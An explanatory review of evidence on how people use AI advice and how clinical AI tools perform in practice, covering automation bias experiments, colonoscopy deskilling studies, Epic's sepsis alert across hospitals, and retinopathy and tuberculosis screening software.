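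Practice scores give a rough idea of how many people had a wrong answer to correct. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the public 52%. If they began the easier test rounds with the same accuracy, the cadets started with a wrong answer in about 60 of the rounds with right advice and corrected around half of them. The public started with a wrong answer in about 380 and corrected around a fifth. These estimates are uncertain because the counts are small and the test rounds were harder than practice. Still, they suggest that, despite nearly identical rejection rates, the cadets may have been better at using right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice.

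The cadets also responded more to the adviser's description than the public did. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rates were almost equal. The researchers interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description was unrelated to accuracy in the experiment, because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. Responding to such descriptions is a good habit only where claims about testing are true, and Patriot crews in 2003 had also heard favorable accounts of their system.

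Two features of the experiment probably made wrong advice less dangerous than it would be in the field. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's label from the start. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so someone with 77% accuracy who could not check it would do best to ignore it. With a system that was right 90% of the time, the same reluctance to switch would lead to more errors than following the advice. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to act on a threat the system had failed to flag.

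### Whether training made the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and decision-making, and has recently added instruction on working with AI. Cadets also expect to use AI systems in combat, which gives them a strong reason to learn when to doubt them. The researchers think this education probably helped, but say they cannot prove it.

Differences in skill could also explain the gap. The public averaged 52% in practice, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, which suggests that many of them had not learned to tell the aircraft apart. Someone who is guessing has no grounds for rejecting wrong advice. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which is evidence against this explanation. But five two-choice questions measure skill crudely, so the adjustment removes only part of skill's influence.

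The groups differed in other ways. The public took the survey in nine countries in 2022, and the cadets took it at one American academy in May 2025, by which time AI had become far more familiar. The researchers argue that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, but they accept that the later date partly explains the cadets' higher scores for AI knowledge. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the public, while 59% of the cadets were studying science or engineering, against 36% of the public. Of the 529 cadets invited by email, 236 took part in return for a very small course bonus, and they may have been more conscientious than those who did not.

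Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the result. The cadets knew more about AI on average, but in the regression, people with more AI knowledge and experience were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Trust in AI made no detectable difference either. If West Point's training helped, it may have done so by giving cadets practice in making careful decisions under pressure, which the survey did not measure. The cadets may also have taken the task more seriously.

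The experiment did not assign participants to receive training or go without it. A better test would randomly select some cadets to take a course a term earlier than the others, and run the aircraft task between the two courses. It would have to report results separately for right and wrong advice, to distinguish better judgement from added suspicion.

The content of such a course also matters. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best design measures against automation bias make people engage critically with the system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

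### A little knowledge of AI

The public group in the cadet experiment came from a much larger survey. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same aircraft task to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. The study scored respondents' background in AI from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI products.

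People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice in an estimated 20% of cases, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to check.

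However, the study counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The rise from 20% to 25% therefore shows that people with some knowledge relied on AI more, but not that they relied on it too much, since some of them were correcting their own mistakes.

The evidence for the fall among experts is also weaker than the evidence for the rise. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The published coefficients put the peak of the fitted curve at a score of about 0.42, above the scores of at least three-quarters of the participants. At 0.86, the highest score anyone achieved, the curve gives a rate of about 19%, close to that of complete beginners. The 16% seems to belong to a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached. The raw averages, which are not adjusted for country, age and other factors, did peak earlier, near the average score of 0.22.

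Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that West Point had moved the cadets past the peak and towards good calibration. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale, which is past the peak in the raw averages but almost exactly at the peak of the fitted curve. People at that peak would be expected to change their answers most, but the cadets changed theirs less than the public did.

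The survey gives institutions some reason to worry that a short introduction to AI might make staff more willing to follow a system without making them better at spotting its errors. However, the survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show how such a course would affect someone who took it.

### Radiologists with different experience

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks with chest X-rays. The effect of AI assistance varied among radiologists, and years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict it. This suggests that hospitals cannot rely on these characteristics to decide which radiologists should have AI assistance.

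This may not conflict with the cadet result. All 140 radiologists were qualified to read X-rays, while many members of the public could barely do the aircraft task. Training might greatly improve people's ability to judge advice as they go from guessing to competence, but further years might add little. Familiarity with AI predicted little in either study.

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that AI helps more where people alone outperform it, but a head of radiology cannot use this pattern to predict which members of the department will benefit. Yu and colleagues' result suggests that job titles do not predict this either. The department would have to compare each radiologist's readings with and without the system, on enough cases to distinguish a real effect from chance.

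### Polish endoscopists after AI arrived

Operators' skills can also change after they start using an AI system. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that these systems raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

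Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether colonoscopies done without AI changed after doctors had got used to working with it. Four Polish centres had installed a detection system in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off automatically according to the date. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

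In the three months before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to depend on the system and were less attentive without it. They cite experiments in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on and doctors reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support.

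Detection with the AI on was 25.3%. The AI seems to have raised detection by about three percentage points compared with the other examinations in the same months. Detection with AI was still about three points lower than in the months before AI was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had lost skill, the AI made up for only half of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the same problem could affect randomised trials, where doctors in the comparison group may already be used to AI. If so, those trials would exaggerate its benefit.

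Detection was lower in the second period both with and without AI, which could also be because those patients had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The second group of patients was somewhat younger on average, which would lower detection, but included more men, which would raise it. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

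The extra work might also have affected the doctors directly, since tired or hurried doctors miss more adenomas whether or not they have used AI before. If they were examining almost twice as many people, they may have spent less time on each one, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

The fall was also uneven, and was largest in the two centres that started with the highest detection rates. This might partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. An explanation that applies to all users of AI would have to account for such a difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for cancer, hardly changed.

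Budzyń and colleagues list many of these limitations. Replying to published letters about the study, three of them called it "hypothesis-generating" and said that better trials should establish whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because the national registry records this without waiting for laboratory results. Their rates are therefore not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

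| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found more polyps with AI, but the experienced doctors did not. Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it.

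Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors might become less watchful while AI is part of their routine and recover once it is gone. If so, the danger is greater for a hospital that has AI in only some of its examination rooms, or whose system breaks down for a day, than for one that stops using AI altogether.

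The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a smaller lasting effect. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall of about five percentage points. The inexperienced doctors went through the phases in a fixed order over up to about two years, during which they would normally have improved, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

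A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues has the same problem. Detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons.

The trial gives another reason not to equate experience with skill. Even before they had AI, the inexperienced doctors found polyps more often than the experienced ones. They may have looked more carefully or overestimated the size of small polyps, and the two groups' patients differed. AI still helped the inexperienced doctors, so a lack of skill may not fully explain the benefit.

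### Keeping skills when the system is off

A system may be worth keeping even if its users lose some unaided skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination. If software reliably spots polyps, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. Relying on the software becomes unsafe when it fails and nobody can still find polyps well without it.

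They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the system off. A hospital that records only results with AI knows how reliably it performs with the system, but cannot tell whether its unaided performance is falling. They report no test of either recommendation. Mori told Scientific American that there was no established solution to deskilling.

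Pedersen and colleagues would give doctors in training priority for AI because trainees gained the most from it. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who wait for the software's markings may never learn to search the bowel systematically. They want trainees to have regular sessions without AI and separate assessments of their skills. Both proposals could be right, since trainees can find more polyps with AI and still need practice for when it is unavailable.

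## One sepsis alert in many hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, which also supplies their electronic health records, so researchers have been able to test nearly identical software on very different patients. In one network of nine hospitals, the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, ranged from 0.72 to 0.54, which is barely better than guessing.

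Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, IHPI. Early treatment saves lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast pulse have many other causes. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, says in the article that sepsis is often unclear while it is unfolding, though it is certain after the fact.

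### From health record to alert

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or hospital stays) at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model uses penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each item of information about a patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The inputs included antibiotics that staff had already prescribed.

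The score runs from 0 to 100, and the software recalculates it every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses the threshold that triggers an alert, who receives the alert, and what that person should do, such as examine the patient or order blood tests. It can also silence repeat alerts about the same patient for some hours.

### Michigan's test of the first version

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (about 7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's documents.

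At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, with a sensitivity of 33%. Only 843 of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they ignored every repeat alert.

The model added even less to what staff already knew. In 660 of the 843 cases, the patient received timely antibiotics. An alert might have sped up treatment in the other 183 cases, or one for every 38 hospitalisations the model flagged.

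Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit physicians and nurses better. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at a threshold of 6 and would have missed more. It also would not have raised the AUROC.

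The number of alerts can also change suddenly within one hospital. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) found a similar problem at other hospitals. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, reports that alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic even though hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and had fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were severely ill, but even correct alerts took up time when staff had little of it.

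### Case mix, definitions and timing

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compares nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients (University of Michigan IHPI, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

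Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained the figures for each hospital. Two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12% had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, while the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, both had AUROCs of 0.72. But the two hospitals with rates of about 12% account for most of this pattern. Among the other seven, the sepsis rate and the AUROC were only weakly related, and one hospital with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of only 0.60.

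The model has a lower AUROC at hospitals with more sepsis, probably because their patients are also sicker in general. A high base rate does not lower an AUROC by itself. Patients who are having chemotherapy or whose kidneys are failing may have abnormal blood tests and vital signs without sepsis, which makes them hard to distinguish from patients who have it. The task is easier at a hospital that treats many minor injuries, such as sprained ankles.

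Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found the same effect within one health system, Mass General Brigham in the north-eastern United States. They studied the second version of Epic's model, which they had trained on the health system's own patients. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

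The alert's AUROC for the whole stay was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. More than two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Those patients rarely had sepsis and were easy to rank as low risk, so including them raised the overall AUROC without making the alert more useful to ward nurses.

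The definition of sepsis matters too, because researchers have no definitive test to compare the model with. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and scores:

| Definition | Main purpose | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
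| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The SEP-1 definition gives the highest AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, partly because it counts fewer than half as many cases. A vendor and a hospital using different definitions could disagree in good faith about which of two models is better.

That seems to be part of what happened in 2021. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and timed its onset by when a clinician intervened. Singh thought this definition had little clinical use but said Epic's analysis was not wrong. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues that also used diagnostic codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the first version, at the top of Epic's range.

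Timing a prediction by the clinician's response creates another problem. If a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, a model that uses antibiotics as an input will raise the patient's score. The model will then appear to have predicted a diagnosis that the doctor had already made. When Kamran and colleagues tested the first version using only scores from before treatment began, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) concludes that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology".

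The second version seems to have largely overcome this. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 held up when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before staff ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first test for lactic acid, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Precision rose, which suggests that sepsis was more common in the group used for this comparison. The fall may therefore be due as much to sicker patients as to scores that depend on doctors' actions.

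### A version trained on each hospital's patients

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also train it on their own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version, so the older findings remain relevant to many patients.

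Patel and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools at 34 sites. The pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), which does not overlap with Epic's range. That estimate comes from only three studies, all of the model's first version. Nine of its 11 sets of results come from the nine-hospital comparison and the other two from Michigan, and it leaves out Cull and colleagues' higher figure. Almost all the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform at any one hospital.

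In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson made a similar point about the first version. The spokesperson said that the current model has built-in localisation to handle differences between sites, and that researchers have independently validated it in four health systems.

That validation is Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 encounters. All four health systems had trained the model on their own patients. To make the results comparable, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

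| Health system | Sepsis rate | Median stay | AUROC | Threshold | PPV | False alarms among patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.9 days | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 17% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 1.25 days | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 12% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.2 days | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 6% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.2 days | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4% |

Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large academic hospital that takes complex cases. Emory's data came from six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth's from a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients.

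The second version outperformed the first at all four systems, where the older model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the systems still differed after local training. Emory would get many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14, and Michigan would miss more sepsis at Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but Oregon has a higher PPV, meaning an alert there is more likely to be correct, because sepsis is over three times as common in Oregon.

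It is unclear how much the local training helped, because the second version also has a different algorithm and revised inputs, and no health system ran it without local training. Testing Epic's claim would require running the new model on the same patients with and without local training.

Length of stay probably explains some of Michigan's false alarms. The false-alarm rate for individual scores, judged over the next four hours, was 4% at both Michigan and MetroHealth. But the software scored a typical Michigan patient 93 times and a typical MetroHealth patient 11 times, so a Michigan patient had far more chances to cross the threshold at least once. A hospital with long stays can therefore have more false alarms per patient even when each score is no more likely to be wrong.

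The 60% sensitivity also overstates how many cases the model would catch. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity there to about 42%.

The alerts were live, so they might have prompted staff to order cultures and antibiotics. Because these orders form part of the Sepsis-3 definition, an alert could have increased the chance that it would be counted as correct. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model silently. Their PPV of 20% at the same sensitivity is within the range of the four systems, so the live alerts probably did not distort the results much.

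Wong, Currey and colleagues estimate that with the new model, staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts, but the ones that remain are no more accurate.

### Sepsis Watch in four Ohio emergency departments

Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model that Duke University developed in North Carolina, seems to have kept its performance much better at new sites. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 205,005 encounters at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. Two of the departments are in hospitals and two are freestanding. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, although the model had been trained on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015.

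Michigan's 2021 test of Epic's model covered people in hospital, whereas the Ohio test of Duke's model covered everyone who came to an emergency department and stopped following them after 36 hours. Most emergency visits end without admission, and Epic's second version also scores about 0.90 in that setting. The two tests therefore don't show that Duke's model works across hospitals while Epic's doesn't.

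In a study cited by Dutta and colleagues, Currey and Tarabichi tested both versions of Epic's model in one emergency department, using Sepsis-3. They found AUROCs of 0.77 for the first version, which had scored 0.63 at Michigan, and 0.90 for the second. On this rough comparison, about half of the gap between 0.63 and Sepsis Watch's average of 0.92 comes from the patients and the definition of sepsis, and the other half from a better model.

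The preprint of the Ohio study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, shows differences between the four departments that the AUROCs don't reflect. When the model caught 60% of cases at each department, its PPV was 16% at the department with the highest AUROC (0.960) and 20% to 24% at the other three. If each department instead set its threshold for a PPV of 20%, the model would catch 27% of cases at that department and 76% at the largest one.

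The Ohio study's definition of sepsis required a blood culture order, and the model's inputs included medications. Valan and colleagues did not report results for scores calculated before treatment, so the high AUROC may partly reflect what clinicians already suspected.

The study was also retrospective, so nobody in Ohio acted on the scores. At Duke, a team of specialists had designed a workflow for using the system in the emergency department, as *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes. The Ohio result supports moving the model, but the study did not test whether the workflow would also work elsewhere.

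### From a correct alert to a surviving patient

Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Even a model with a perfect AUROC would do little for patients there unless staff acknowledged more of its alerts.

The best-known evidence that clinicians' responses to alerts matter comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Adams and colleagues studied it at five hospitals over more than 590,000 encounters. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises their main result for 6,877 patients with sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

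*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* takes this as evidence that an alert can improve outcomes when a hospital builds it into clinical work. That may be true, but nobody randomised how quickly clinicians responded, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers measured. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner when the signs of sepsis were clear, or when the ward was quiet enough for them to give every patient better care. Patients with confusing symptoms might have waited longer for treatment with or without TREWS.

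The study also compared quick responses with slow or absent ones in hospitals that all had TREWS, so it cannot show how many patients would have died without the system. The commentary credits much of the system's success to nurses and doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that TREWS and Epic's model differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

Evidence on Epic's model is weaker. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one institution introduced an alert based on the first version. Dutta and colleagues warn that staff looking for sepsis may record a larger number of mild cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded patients die. If staff then record 50 milder cases they previously missed, and two of those patients die, the death rate falls from 20% to under 15% and the odds of death fall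 by 31%, even though the same people die. Neither 2026 study of the second version measured its effect on patients' outcomes.

A randomised trial avoids this problem if researchers identify sepsis in the same way in both groups. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies measured effects in practice as well as accuracy. One, a single-centre trial in Thailand, randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without a machine-learning alert. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to 5.5 percentage points. A hospital that is slower to treat sepsis might gain more from the same alert if its staff have time to respond.

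## Eye and chest screening software outside the specialist hospital

Screening programmes look for disease in people who may feel well, often in clinics with no specialist to read an image. Google's software for diabetic eye disease and several companies' software for tuberculosis (TB) could read the images instead, because they have done about as well as human readers on stored images. In ordinary clinics, the eye software often received photographs it could not use, and the TB software's scores meant different things in different populations.

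### Google's eye software on stored photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but treatment often prevents this if doctors find the damage early. Thailand set up a national screening programme in 2013. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), the country had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Half of the specialists worked in Bangkok, while most patients lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise.

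*Deep learning versus human graders* tested Google's software on 25,326 photographs from the Thai programme, with a panel of international specialists deciding the correct answers. The software caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's own graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%. However, the researchers used only photographs clear enough to grade, so the test did not measure how often clinics could take a usable one.

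### Rejected photographs and long journeys

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the software. Emma Beede worked for Google Health. Before the software was introduced, nurses photographed each patient's eyes and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist, who could take up to 10 weeks to reply. Most nurses said they felt able to spot retinopathy themselves but did not know how to judge its severity. The software gave a result and a referral recommendation while the patient was still in the clinic.

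In its first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs. Nurses worked quickly, often in rooms they could not darken. Bright light shrinks the pupil, so the photograph shows less of the retina. An ophthalmologist can often read a photograph with a blurred or dark patch, but the software rejected such photographs even when the rest of the image was clear enough for a confident reading. Nurses then had to retake the photograph or send the patient to a specialist on another day.

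Software that rejects 21% of photographs and correctly reads 95% of the rest gives a correct reading for only 75% of all photographs. Google could have relaxed the quality standard to give more patients a result, but the extra results would probably have been less accurate. The images were poor, and the standard was too strict for the conditions in which nurses had to take them.

The software also needed an internet connection because it processed the photographs on remote servers. Some photographs took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, which held up the queue. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened 100 patients that day instead of 200.

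If the software flagged or rejected a photograph, the nurse was supposed to refer the patient to a hospital that could be far away. One nurse estimated that 40% to 50% of patients declined screening because they thought they would have to make the trip, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part to spare them the hardship. A better model might have prevented some needless referrals, but patients with disease would still have had to travel.

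### Accuracy in the Thai screening programme

The software was accurate in ordinary clinics despite these difficulties. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every image. Specificity was about 95% for both. When the software flagged such retinopathy, it was right 79% of the time.

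The study appeared two years after Beede's, but its screening ran from December 2018 to March 2020, overlapping with her fieldwork, so it does not show that the clinics had since solved their problems with lighting and connections. The model could read most usable photographs correctly while nurses were still struggling to produce them. The study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph, and the specialists were there to catch mistakes. Google and Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok funded the work.

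The sites referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) because of eye disease, unreadable photographs or poor vision. This total matters more to the hospital receiving them than the model's specificity, because each patient needs an appointment. The accuracy figures don't show how many patients reached a specialist and got treatment.

### What a tuberculosis score decides

TB software scores a chest X-ray, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, on how strongly the image suggests the disease. People whose X-rays score above a threshold provide sputum (mucus from the lungs) for a laboratory test to confirm whether they have TB. One such test, Xpert, detects the bacterium's DNA.

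Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has said that programmes may use software instead of human readers to check chest X-rays for TB in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence (WHO, 2021). WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that the accuracy of three products overlapped substantially with that of human readers. Those readers may have been more skilled than the staff who read X-rays in many clinics, so the comparison may understate the software's advantage there. The software looked only for TB, whereas a radiologist might notice another lung disease.

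The scores also predict future illness poorly. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* tested three products on people who lived with a TB patient. The products' AUROCs were 0.87 to 0.91 for TB that was already present, but only 0.60 to 0.65 for TB that developed later. A low score is therefore a poor reason to stop monitoring someone recently exposed.

### Twelve products in South Africa

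Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, ran 12 products on the same X-rays from 774 South Africans, of whom 258 had TB. WHO's target at the time was a sensitivity of 90% with a specificity of 70%. The table gives five of the products at the threshold that brought each one closest to 90% sensitivity:

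| Product | AUROC | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.90 | 0.07 | 89.9% | 67.7% |
| Nexus | 0.90 | 0.48 | 89.9% | 67.1% |
| qXR | 0.88 | 0.18 | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| CAD4TB | 0.84 to 0.86 | 3 (out of 100) | 89.9% | 55.7% |
| RADIFY | below 0.80 | 0.02 | 82.6% | 32.5% |

Lunit and Nexus perform almost identically, but at very different thresholds. If both were set to 0.5, Lunit would find 80% of cases and Nexus would find 89%. No threshold would bring RADIFY near WHO's target.

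Thresholds also failed to transfer between populations. In an earlier evaluation, the same version of CAD4TB had reached 90% sensitivity with a threshold of 50, but in South Africa it would have found only 64% of cases at that threshold. It could have found 90% from the same X-rays with a lower threshold.

WHO's 2021 toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* explains why CAD accuracy differs between populations. People found through community screening often have earlier, milder TB than patients who come to a clinic with symptoms, so their X-rays look more normal. TB is less likely to form lung cavities in people with HIV, which makes it easier to miss. Smoking and other lung diseases can also change how an X-ray looks. These differences affect the software's sensitivity and specificity, whereas a change in the base rate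 alone would not.

Earlier TB can leave scars that look like active disease. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR's specificity was 87% in people who had never had TB but only 37% in those who had. Its sensitivity was 77% in the first group and 87% in the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.14 for the first group and 0.34 for the second would raise sensitivity to 90% in both, but reduce specificity to 66% and 33%. Two-thirds of former patients without active TB would then need a laboratory test, because the model cannot distinguish old damage from new disease well enough.

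The evidence on HIV is less clear. The products generally had lower AUROCs for people with HIV, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 142 participants were known to have HIV and another 144 did not know or report their status, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Earlier studies found that CAD4TB performed significantly worse for people with HIV, and Qin and colleagues suggest that the software may have improved since.

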